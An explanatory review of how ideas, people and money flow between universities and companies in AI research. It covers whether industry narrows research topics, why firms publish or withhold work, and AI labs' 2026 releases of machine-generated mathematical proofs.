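Firms may get more from universities by hiring their graduates than by reading their papers. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, a study of publicly traded American companies between 1980 and 2015. The study covers all industries, so AI is only a small part of it.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because a scientific breakthrough can increase university and company research at the same time without either causing the other. Arora and colleagues needed changes in university science that had nothing to do with technology, and they found them in politics:

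1. They predicted the research budgets of federal agencies from the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set them.
2. They worked out which agencies fund the science closest to each company's work. For PhD graduates, they compared the text of dissertations with the text of the company's patents.
3. They checked how companies responded when politics gave the science relevant to them more or less money.

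The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each product of university science.

| Increase in | Company's patents | Company's scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| PhD dissertations close to its work | +53% | +22% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% |
| Relevant university papers | Little effect | Little effect |

University patents seem to replace companies' own inventions. A company may license a university's invention instead of developing its own, or a start-up may use that invention to compete with the company. Arora and colleagues think competition matters more, because companies' profits also fell.

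Google's purchase of DNNresearch fits the result for graduates well. Anyone could read the AlexNet paper for free, but Google paid to bring in the three people who wrote it. More than half of new computer science PhDs now go into industry, and they take with them much knowledge that reference lists don't record, such as which experiments failed. Borsato and Llerena (2026), in *The US university‑industry link in the R&D of AI*, see a partial return to America's system before the Second World War, with universities again training people through research.

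The finding that papers have little effect is less safe to apply to AI, where large firms still do their own research and so employ people who can use what universities publish. The later journal version of Arora and colleagues' study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, reports that university papers do more for companies near the technological frontier, which is where Google and OpenAI are. It also describes the weak average response as contemporaneous, so an idea that took nine years to get from Cornell to Google would not show up in it.

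### Writing papers together

Co-authors can also pass knowledge to each other before there is anything to cite. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted 1,919 joint papers by companies and universities at AAAI and IJCAI from 2010 to 2023, about 9% of the total. Academics were first authors on roughly 80% of the joint papers in most years. In AI the first author usually does most of the writing, so academics apparently do much of the work on these papers, though they may not have chosen the problem. A PhD student who spends a summer at a company, works on its data and then writes up the results may still list only the university as an affiliation.

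These partnerships often follow local ties. Eight of the ten universities with the most joint papers were Chinese, led by Zhejiang University with 321. The other two were Carnegie Mellon and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University. Zhejiang worked mostly with Alibaba, which is headquartered in the same city, while Tsinghua and Peking universities worked closely with Microsoft. A national average would be a poor guide to how knowledge reaches a university without such a partner.

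Yamauchi and Katsurai also tested whether joint papers differ in content from papers without company authors. They trained a language model to identify which kind a paper was from its abstract. It was right 61% of the time on a balanced test set of around 380 abstracts, where guessing would be right half the time. That is too far above 50% to be luck, so there is some difference, but a small one. However, abstracts leave out a lot, and two papers can describe the same method in the same words even if one team used four GPUs and the other used a company's cluster.

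The fall in joint papers since about 2021 may be limited to AAAI and IJCAI, because *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports growing collaboration between institutions in the five subfields it covers.

### Company and university research have grown more alike

If ideas move freely between firms and universities, both should come to use the same methods and tools in their research. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* looked for this in the full text of 17,783 papers from three leading natural language processing conferences between 2000 and 2022. Researchers labelled 50 papers by hand and used them to train a program to pick out the names of methods, software, data sets and performance measures.

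They then compared how often academic and company papers mentioned each name, using *cosine similarity*, which depends on proportions and ignores the total number of papers. Suppose academics mention BERT 300 times and an older type of network 400 times, while companies mention them 40 and 30 times. The similarity is (300 × 40 + 400 × 30)/(500 × 50) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Here 500 is √(300² + 400²) and 50 is √(40² + 30²), the geometric lengths of the two lists. If companies instead mention BERT 30 times, the older network never, and a third method that academics never mention 40 times, the similarity falls to 0.36.

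Similarity rose slowly for most of the period and much faster after 2018, when both sides began to build on pretrained models such as BERT. Comparing titles and abstracts gave broadly the same result. The similarity also faded faster over time, and papers only three years apart had noticeably less in common than before.

Convergence alone cannot show who is following whom. Academics may have moved toward the companies' models, or both sides may have adopted the same useful tool at once. The researchers found that papers resembled the other side's work more when their references were spread more evenly over academic, company and joint papers. But the relationship was weak. The spread of references and the other factors in the analysis together explained only 5% of the variation.

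Machine translation shows why there may be no single answer to which way ideas travel. IBM researchers published a statistical approach in 1993, and universities spent years developing it further. Around 2014, neural methods from academics began to replace statistical ones. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which they tested on translation, and academics then adopted it.

### Has the flow reversed?

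*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) argues that academia has "lost its role as the driving force" in advancing AI technology. That is a fair description of who builds the largest models, but researchers' reference lists do not support it as a description of where ideas come from.

In the language-processing data, academic, company and joint papers all took more than half of their references from purely academic work throughout 2000–2022. Academia's share of references grew until about 2012, then shrank as deep learning spread, while companies' share grew and that of joint papers rose to about 30%.

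Academics write most papers, so they would get most of the references even if nobody preferred their work. It is fairer to compare companies' share of the references with their share of the research. Companies made up about 20% of the affiliations on the 17,783 papers and 18% of the affiliations on the works those papers cited. The references include older work, from when companies published less, so recent company papers probably do somewhat better than these shares suggest. Even so, the figures don't support the view that companies supply the field's ideas and universities only apply them.

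Ideas now travel both ways. Academics depend on methods and models from companies, while companies still draw on university papers and need university graduates to do their research. The balance may have shifted further toward companies since these counts ended in 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, and the data don't include the papers that study it or build on its successors.

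## Does industry's weight narrow what AI research studies?

Academics who take up methods and models from companies may also take up the companies' choice of subjects, and leave others alone. The argument that this narrows AI research has four steps:

1. Firms prefer methods that suit their hardware, data and products, which since 2012 has mostly meant deep learning.
2. Their papers attract more citations than other papers.
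3. Other researchers follow the work they cite, or choose subjects that company money and models make easier to study.
4. The field as a whole ends up exploring fewer ideas.

The usual worry about a narrow field is lock-in, where so much has been invested in one design that switching becomes too costly. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) gives the example of the car, where the combustion engine beat steam and electricity long before people worried about carbon dioxide. Neural networks show the value of keeping alternatives alive, because a minority of researchers kept working on them until fast chips made them practical.

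A field can also narrow without companies' influence. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which each researcher gains by improving the dominant technology, even though everyone would be better off if some researchers kept developing an alternative.

### How a topic model measures diversity

Klinger and colleagues downloaded the 1.84 million preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers from four subject categories, and added papers from other categories if their abstracts used unusually many AI terms. They ran a topic model, which is software that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. One group, "registration, medical imaging, MRI, scans, volumes", is recognisably a subject. The software found 750 groups, and the team dropped 193 that were too generic or too hard to interpret.

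The model describes each paper as a mixture of topics, so adding up the papers gives each topic's share of the field in a given year. Klinger's team turned these shares into three kinds of diversity measure:

- **Balance** is high when papers are spread evenly over topics. One version is Shannon entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i*.
- **Rao–Stirling diversity** also takes account of how different the topics are. It is Σ *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ* over all pairs of different topics, where the distance *dᵢⱼ* is large if topics *i* and *j* rarely appear in the same paper.
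- **Weitzman diversity** adds up distances between topics and ignores their size, so a topic with ten papers counts as much as one with ten thousand.

The measures can disagree, as they do for these three imaginary fields. "Distant" topics are 0.8 apart and "similar" ones 0.2.

| Field | Balance | Rao–Stirling | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four distant topics with 25% each | 2.00 | 0.60 | High |
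| The same topics, one with 85% and three with 5% | 0.85 | 0.22 | Just as high |
| Four similar topics with 25% each | 2.00 | 0.15 | Low |

### Diversity rose, then levelled off

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and more smoothly, then also flattened. The results were broadly the same when Klinger's team used another topic model, another definition of AI, or an equal number of papers from each year, though in some versions diversity declined at the end.

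The variety of AI research rose strongly in the years when deep learning took off and company papers gained their citation lead, so the word "narrowing" overstates the change. If companies were narrowing the field then, something else more than offset it. Klinger and colleagues think researchers were trying deep learning in many new settings, and that this source of variety later ran out.

### What companies choose to study

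There is fairly good evidence that firms prefer certain subjects. In Klinger's data, papers with a company author were more often about recommendation systems, advertising, language and using GPUs efficiently. Other papers were more often about medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics, and about alternatives to deep learning such as symbolic reasoning and evolutionary algorithms. Yue compared the same researchers on company and university teams and found a similar pattern, with their work shifting toward computer science and away from medicine on company teams.

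One exception is self-driving vehicles, which academics wrote about more. The subject needs a lot of data and has obvious commercial value, so companies may publish less of their work on it.

Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, examined 78,187 papers on language processing from 1965 to 2022. The share with an author from one of the 100 largest listed technology companies rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. That is well below the 36% another study found for companies of every kind, partly because the list leaves out private firms such as OpenAI. Many companies published research related to their products. Salesforce, whose software handles customer communication, concentrated on dialogue systems, and Google's parent Alphabet on machine translation. But Microsoft published on all of the 15 most common topics. The study does not compare the range of topics companies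 study with the range universities study.

Klinger and colleagues compared the diversity of topics in papers with and without a company author by repeatedly drawing 1,000 of each, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure.

The difference nearly disappears when individual organisations are compared. Klinger's team used data from 2018 to 2020 to compare 188 companies, universities and other institutions that had each published at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much each one published. They estimated the effect of being a company in 18 ways. Only five of the estimates are statistically significant by the usual standard, although the table marks all 18 with at least one star. Three of the five come from models that also give each organisation its own baseline. Since a company remains a company from year to year, those models cannot properly separate the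 effect of being a company from the baseline. The other two are among the nine simpler estimates.

Both results could be true if companies mostly resemble one another while universities differ. For example, ten firms that all work on vision, language and advertising would be narrow as a group, even if each covered as many topics as a typical university. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the narrowest organisations in the data, along with Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain.

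### Do other researchers follow?

Companies accounted for less than 20% of institutional participation in AI papers on arXiv, and that share had not grown much in the years before 2020. This is too small a share for companies to narrow the field by themselves, so the argument that industry narrows AI research depends on their influence over everyone else.

Klinger and colleagues use citations as a rough measure of that influence. Papers with a company author had about 2.5 times as many citations as others from the same year with similar teams. Adjusting for topic as well lowers this to 2.1 times, so the popularity of the subjects companies work on explains only part of the difference. But citations don't always show influence over what gets studied, because a researcher can cite a Google model and then study something else.

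Giziński and colleagues came closer to measuring whether researchers follow industry's lead by tracking phrases from cited abstracts into later ones, using data up to 2020. Large technology companies had a noticeably bigger advantage in spreading phrases about data, which fits the idea that firms pull the field toward methods that need a lot of it. However, of the 251 phrases that spread most readily, 70 were medical terms, more than in any other category. Medicine is a subject universities specialise in, so academic interests evidently spread too.

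Academics may also study a company's model because they cannot afford to train their own. The company then influences their choice of subject, whether or not anyone admires its papers.

### Money and selection

Company grants may also narrow what academics study. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of these, 77 had received money from at least one of 14 technology companies, 72 apparently had not, and 118 could not be classified because there was too little information. The published figure of 52% excludes these 118, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%.

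When past jobs, internships and PhD fellowships are also counted, 84% of the professors with known histories had some financial tie to these companies. This very broad definition includes someone who spent a summer at IBM twenty years ago. Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 58% had direct company funding, the same share as among AI professors in general, so companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists.

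Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, whose research council funded a lot of sound science, most of it unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The comparison illustrates how a funder can change which questions scientists ask without anyone faking a result. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect and do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research.

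Ties like these were also common among authors at the main language-processing conference of 2022. Abdalla and colleagues found that 66% of the faculty with information online had received company funding, and 74% of the students had held a company internship or scholarship. The faculty figure was 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe. If company funding narrows research, European professors should cover a wider range of subjects than American ones, other things being equal, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

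Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how funding could redirect a field even if every scientist in it remains honest, a process they call "industrial selection". A company funds researchers whose existing methods and interests suit it, without interfering in their work. Those researchers publish more, win promotion, and become editors and reviewers. Something like this happened in heart medicine, where drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeat look safe and effective.

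Their article is about research into the effects of technology, especially social media, not about how to build AI. Companies have a direct interest in what that research finds, and they control the data. They can hold back unwelcome findings, restrict access to their platforms, or choose partners whose study designs they approve. This does not show that Google's grants steer academics toward deep learning, where the company is less interested in a particular answer than in better methods.

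*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* tests whether industry ties are linked to what researchers study. About half of the 295 papers it examines had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Such ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies that blame users. But companies may have funded people who already studied users, and the researchers say they cannot prove that the money changed what anyone studied.

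### Topics since large language models took over

Klinger's data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a much more recent measurement, based on the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. It compares pairs of papers from the same year using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they share no terms. If two papers each use two terms equally often and share one of them, the distance is about 0.71.

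The average distance fell at an almost constant rate in computer science but hardly changed in physics or mathematics. The decline began well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI.

This is good evidence that computer science has become more uniform, but AI research may not have. If AI grew from 30% to 60% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%, so the average distance between papers would fall even if AI research stayed as varied as before. Some of the decline could also come from more standardised writing. The share of computer science papers with the same seven sections in the same order rose from 1% to 19%, and Bekkerman's team found that standard wording explained much of an apparent loss of diversity in biomedicine.

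*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025.

| Year | All papers | Papers with a language-model keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Under 4% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% |

After three years, language models are the subject of almost a fifth of the papers at these conferences. Papers without a language-model keyword also nearly doubled over the same period, from about 8,400 to 16,100. Language models have taken a larger share of a growing field, but the number of papers on most other subjects has not fallen. Some older subjects have stopped growing. At the language conference ACL, papers on machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022.

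Smaller studies give a mixed picture:

- *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) sorted language-processing papers from an earlier and a later period into 70 topics. None disappeared, and 39 were about equally common in both periods. "About equally" is generous, though, because it allows one period to have half as many papers again as the other.
- *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that bias and fairness made up a shrinking share of that research after mid-2023.
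- *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* found that active language researchers published 4% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025. A subject can therefore seem to fade at one conference because its authors have moved to another.

None of these recent studies compares papers with and without company authors. Poleg's *Corporate Participation in AI Research by Topic* sorts papers this way, however, and reports that companies' participation varies sharply between subjects. That supports the idea that firms prefer some subjects, but not that other researchers adopt those preferences.

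### Other reasons for a field to converge

Researchers may concentrate on deep learning because it works. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that the method carried a stigma until striking results on a widely understood benchmark changed people's minds. Those results came from AlexNet, a university project.

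Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are a more recent example. Khanbayov and Kurban found 128 papers on them in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025, a rise about as abrupt as that of language models. This rise followed a 2020 paper by three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A university's idea can evidently attract researchers as quickly as a company's, although companies' popular image generators surely helped.

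Benchmarks, which companies did not invent, also push researchers toward the same methods. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the American defence research agency DARPA made shared tests the norm in AI and so encouraged the move from symbolic methods to machine learning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmark culture helps explain why rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded after about 2014. If a good publication requires a record score, the safe choice is to improve a proven method slightly, at least as much for a PhD student who needs papers as for an engineer at Google.

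Shared tools can both widen and narrow what researchers study. Free software such as PyTorch and downloadable models let small groups work in fields they could not otherwise afford to enter, but they also make approaches that don't use them harder by comparison. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that common tools and benchmarks have created momentum behind models that produce text one piece at a time, leaving alternatives less explored.

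The disagreement is partly about which kind of diversity counts. If a hundred groups apply the same neural network to cancer, crops and court records, they study many subjects with one method. Topic models mix subjects and methods, so a spread of applications can hide a loss of methods. This may have happened between 2012 and 2017. For anyone worried about lock-in, variety in methods matters more than variety in subjects.

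### Industry's influence and deep learning's success

No study so far separates the influence of industry from the success of deep learning. The two are hard to separate because deep learning improves with more hardware and data, companies supplied both, and the better results persuaded academics to adopt it. An academic who switched to deep learning in 2016 could truthfully say that it worked, but it might have worked less well without the companies' spending. A rival method might also have done better with the same investment.

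Ahmed and Wahed's comparison of conferences measures the two together. Klinger and colleagues call their own analysis descriptive, and suggest checking whether organisations change subjects after they start to collaborate with companies or cite them more, and whether researchers change subjects after they move to a company. Yue has done part of this, but a professor changing subjects when writing with a company team is not evidence that anyone outside the team does the same.

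A better test would use a change in company support that had nothing to do with the research, such as a firm closing a grant programme to cut costs. If company money had been keeping academics in deep learning, those who lost it should gradually move to other subjects more than similar academics who kept their funding. If they had chosen deep learning because it works, most would continue working on it.

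## Why do firms publish at all, and are they publishing less?

Companies could influence AI research only because they made so much of their work public. Arrow's theory suggests that they should have kept it secret, since rivals can use a published result for free.

### What a firm gets for a free paper

Recruitment is the best-documented reason firms publish. Scientists accept lower pay from employers who let them publish, and top firms hire many people who have written conference papers. Researchers who publish also stay in touch with academics and hear about new work sooner.

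*A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge* (Jee and Sohn, 2023) reviews several less obvious reasons why firms publish. One is to stop a rival from patenting a method, since nobody can patent a method that is already public. Publishing also costs the firm much less than taking out a patent itself.

Firms also have a reason to publish early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which approach will win. A firm may then have less to fear from imitators than from the field settling on a different approach, and a paper can persuade people to adopt the firm's. Iron producers in nineteenth-century England also shared their production designs with one another instead of patenting them.

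Releasing free software has similar benefits. Google gave away TensorFlow and Meta gave away PyTorch, both used for building neural networks. Outsiders find bugs, new employees already know the tools, and Meta can run university researchers' PyTorch code without rewriting it. TensorFlow also worked well with the chips that Google rents out.

Firms can get most of these benefits while publishing only some of what they know, a strategy economists call *selective revealing*. IBM publishes a great deal of AI research but also holds many AI patents and keeps the key knowledge behind its Watson platform secret. Hartmann and Henkel describe another version, in which a firm publishes the method and keeps the data that makes it profitable.

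The strategy works as long as rivals cannot easily get what the firm holds back. In 2017 few organisations could have used the transformer at Google's scale. Five years later OpenAI had the chips, text and money to build ChatGPT on it. A similar paper would now help competitors much more, which is probably the simplest reason to expect firms to publish less.

### Patents that follow a paper

Firms may also learn from the people who build on their papers. Jee and Sohn looked for signs of this in patents:

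1. They collected 5,835 papers from leading AI conferences and journals between 2006 and 2016. Each had at least one author from one of 86 listed companies that sponsored the conferences.
2. For each paper, they found the later papers in the same conferences and journals that cited it. They call this group the *knowledge spillover pool*.
3. They searched for patent applications up to 2017 that cited any paper in the pool, and separated the original firm's applications from everyone else's.

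For example, Microsoft might publish a method for recognising speech, a university group might improve it, and a later Microsoft patent might cite the university's paper.

Jee and Sohn then used a Cox regression, a standard method for studying how often events happen. It assumes that the rate of new patents at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …)

Here λ₀ is a baseline rate that changes as the paper ages. Each *x* is a feature of the paper or its pool, such as the number of papers in the pool, and each β is the strength of that feature's effect. For the firm's own patents, the estimated β for pool size is 0.0228, so ten more papers multiply the firm's rate by exp(0.228), or about 1.26.

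| Change in the pool | Firm's own patent rate | Outsiders' patent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more papers | +26% | +7% |
| Topics closer to the firm's paper, by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 | +26% | +11% |

A larger share of company papers in the pool did not clearly favour either side.

Jee and Sohn conclude that the firm gains more than outsiders as the pool of papers grows, but its gain is larger only in percentage terms. They found 146 patent applications by the original firms and 5,533 by outsiders, about 38 times as many. At those rates, ten more papers in the pool would lead to roughly ten extra patents by outsiders for every extra one by the firm. Outsiders include every other inventor in the world, so a single rival could still gain less than the firm.

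Firms also seem to rarely get patents from the papers they publish. At most about one paper in 40 led to a patent by the same company, although papers from 2015 and 2016 had little time to do so.

The study cannot show whether publishing caused the patents. A strong paper on a subject the firm cares about will attract more followers, and the firm will probably patent more in that area anyway. Jee and Sohn acknowledge that they had no direct measure of a paper's quality. They also did not compare the papers with similar work that firms kept secret. About 19% of the patents' citations to papers in the pools were of a kind that casts doubt on the invention's novelty, so some of those papers were obstacles to a patent rather than sources of ideas.

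Learning from followers therefore seems to be a bonus rather than the main reason to publish. Influence over the field may matter more. In an earlier study of the same field, *Firms' influence on the evolution of published knowledge*, Jee and Sohn (2022) found that papers with a company author shaped the path of later research more than other papers did, especially if all the authors worked for companies.

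### Fewer company papers among the most cited

Companies are not publishing fewer papers in total. The number of preprints with a company author tripled between 2021 and 2025 because firms hired so many people. But researchers publish much less after they join a company, and the share of conference papers with company funding fell slightly after 2020.

The decline is in the most-cited papers. Stanford HAI listed the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year and found that industry produced 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only 6 in 2024.

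This count includes only papers by companies alone and puts joint papers with universities in a separate group. In 2024, Google appeared on seven of the top 100 papers, one more than the whole industry category. Microsoft and Tencent appeared on five each, Amazon on four and Baidu on three. Together, the five companies appeared 24 times, so most of the highly cited company research that year seems to have been joint work.

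The distinction doesn't explain the whole fall, however. Google's count, which includes its joint papers, fell from 20 in 2022 to seven in 2024, and Microsoft's fell from nine to five.

All papers from 2024 have also had less time to collect citations, so this would explain the decline only if company papers took longer than others to be cited, and there is no obvious reason why they would.

Technical reports missing from the OpenAlex database could matter more. Even if five were missing from the 2024 list, adding them would raise the industry figure from six to 11, still well below 19. The lists for earlier years may have similar gaps.

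So the fall is probably real, at least for Google and Microsoft, though smaller than the drop from 19 to six suggests. But it does not prove that they are holding papers back. The list always has 100 places, and researchers in China took 41 of them in 2024, up from 34 in 2023. Google could lose places simply because other people wrote more popular papers.

### Stricter review at Google DeepMind

More direct evidence suggests that Google DeepMind has become less willing to publish. In April 2025, seven of its current and former scientists told the *Financial Times* that papers faced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

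At DeepMind, papers on generative AI that managers consider "strategic" now wait six months before publication. Authors often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

A six-month delay in publication matters more in AI than in most sciences, because the computing power used to train notable models roughly doubles in that time. By the time a competitor gets the paper, the method may no longer be the best available.

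ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind also blocked some papers completely. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Blocking papers could do more harm than delaying them. If a lab's model beats a rival's in five of ten experiments and the lab publishes only those five, readers will see only the wins.

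The accounts of seven mostly anonymous scientists are not enough to establish how many papers DeepMind delayed or blocked. joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides* reports the company's reply that the rules spare researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This is consistent with the scientists' accounts, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers on biology, safety and robotics while withholding the few that would most help a competitor train a better chatbot.

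At Meta, job cuts were the bigger threat to open research. In October 2025 the company cut about 600 positions from its AI division, including some at FAIR, the laboratory that created PyTorch and had long been one of the most open in industry.

### Reports that leave out the recipe

When a company releases a major model today, it usually publishes a technical report or a *model card*, a shorter document that describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and its risks. Researchers who use the model have to cite the report or card, even if it hardly explains how the model works.

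OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave detailed test results but omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since followed this pattern by not disclosing the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of the largest recent models.

Even safety information can be sparse. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and published a six-page model card three weeks later. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a group of politicians called the delay a failure to honour a public commitment and complained that the card lacked substantive detail about external tests. A DeepMind spokesperson defended the company's conduct.

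Stanford HAI has tracked part of this change by recording whether training code is released. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four had fully open-source code. In 2020, models with open code were about as common as models without any.

Releasing training code is a strict test of openness. A company can explain a method well in a paper without releasing the code, and many models that anyone can download come without it. These figures therefore show that outsiders can rarely repeat the work exactly but may still learn from it.

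Chinese companies illustrate the difference. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model along with a technical report that described the model's design and gave figures for its training:

| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit |
| Can others download the weights? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Withheld | 671 billion | Up to 32 billion |
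| Training text | Withheld | Amount given (14.8 trillion tokens), text withheld | Released |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld | Released |

DeepSeek reported that training its model took about 2.8 million GPU hours. An academic with four of the same GPUs would need 80 years to repeat it, so the lack of computing power is a bigger obstacle than the missing code. But that academic can study the finished model and try its design at a smaller scale, neither of which is possible with GPT-4.

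Chinese companies do not always release their models' weights. Alibaba made many of its Qwen models available for download, but offered Qwen3-Max, one of its largest, only as an online service. A company with few foreign customers has good reason to give models away, because it gains users and a reputation abroad and has little revenue there to lose. That reason weakens as its paid services grow.

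### Proofs from unreleased models

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began publishing many scientific results from models that nobody else could use. OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August. The company announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

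OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with nine members including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Another member, Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that its members take no money and have accepted no limits on what they may say, apart from confidentiality.

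The group asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that the labs stop testing advanced problems on closed models. The rest of its advice is for labs that continue.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

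OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the group's advice. The company followed some of it closely and some only in part:

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers | OpenAI's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Publish a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | Ten summaries |
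| Give the time and computing cost of every result | Estimates of computing power |
| Provide proofs that a computer can check, as far as possible | Such proofs for many results, with more to follow |
| Disclose how many similar problems the model failed to solve | Statistics on the roughly 4,000 problems it tried |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and other programmes |

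Ordinary papers almost never include the number of attempts, which is useful to know. The model failed on most of the problems it tried, unless many of the 722 papers contain solutions to several problems each. Without the number of attempts, a reader might have guessed that the model could solve nearly anything.

More results followed on 26 October. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models had proved a major conjecture about how waves focus and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of papers had relied on this hypothesis, which held that the time to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size.

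OpenAI published both proofs in full and invited three experts to lead efforts to check and explain the refutation, according to Yang (2026) in the Chinese news site DoNews. Two of the experts, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the hypothesis.

Anthropic posted its own refutation, for which an unreleased version of its Claude model had found the core algorithm. In November the company published four cryptography papers in the same way, again with machine-checked proofs.

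The motives fit the older account of selective revealing. Mathematical results bring a company fame and help it attract recruits, and a proof about waves does not help competitors train a model. In 2015 Google published the method of distillation but kept its voice-search model private. OpenAI now publishes what its model discovers but keeps the model and the method of building it private. AGMAI urged the labs not to use mathematical results as marketing.

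### Checking a result without the model

A mathematical proof is unusually well suited to this kind of release because readers can check it from the text alone, without knowing where it came from. To test a company's claim that a new training method halves its costs, by contrast, outsiders need the model, the data and a great many chips.

OpenAI's machine-checked proofs use Lean, a programming language that rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This removes the need to trust the company and saves human referees from reading hundreds of long arguments line by line.

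*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement claims. Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. "There is a program that solves every puzzle quickly" is a remarkable statement, but "For every puzzle, there is a program that solves it quickly" is trivial, because each program could just store one answer. Lean would accept a correct proof of either. AGMAI therefore wants labs to provide the statement in a separate file, so that software can compare it with what the proof establishes.

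Lean is also of little help outside mathematics and theoretical computer science. A finding in biology, for example, would need to be tested in a laboratory. OpenAI's October release included a physics result on the mathematical foundations of the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and the company asked experts, including a Nobel laureate, to examine it.

### Citing it and building on it

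Other researchers can use a published theorem freely, and some posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days. They can also look for faster algorithms now that the hypothesis no longer rules them out. Understanding takes longer, and nobody could fully explain many of these papers on the day of publication, although mathematicians normally expect an author to understand the argument, take responsibility for it, and answer questions at seminars. The Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry, recommends that formal proofs supplement existing practice rather than replace it.

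Citing the papers is also awkward because a page on GitHub can change or vanish, which is why AGMAI asked for permanent identifiers and a record of every revision. Like technical reports, the papers may also be missing from the citation databases, in which case some of the best-known results of 2026 would not count toward industry's share of publications. If the databases include them, one company's release in one day would add 722 papers, about 60% as many as five leading AI conferences published in all of 2014.

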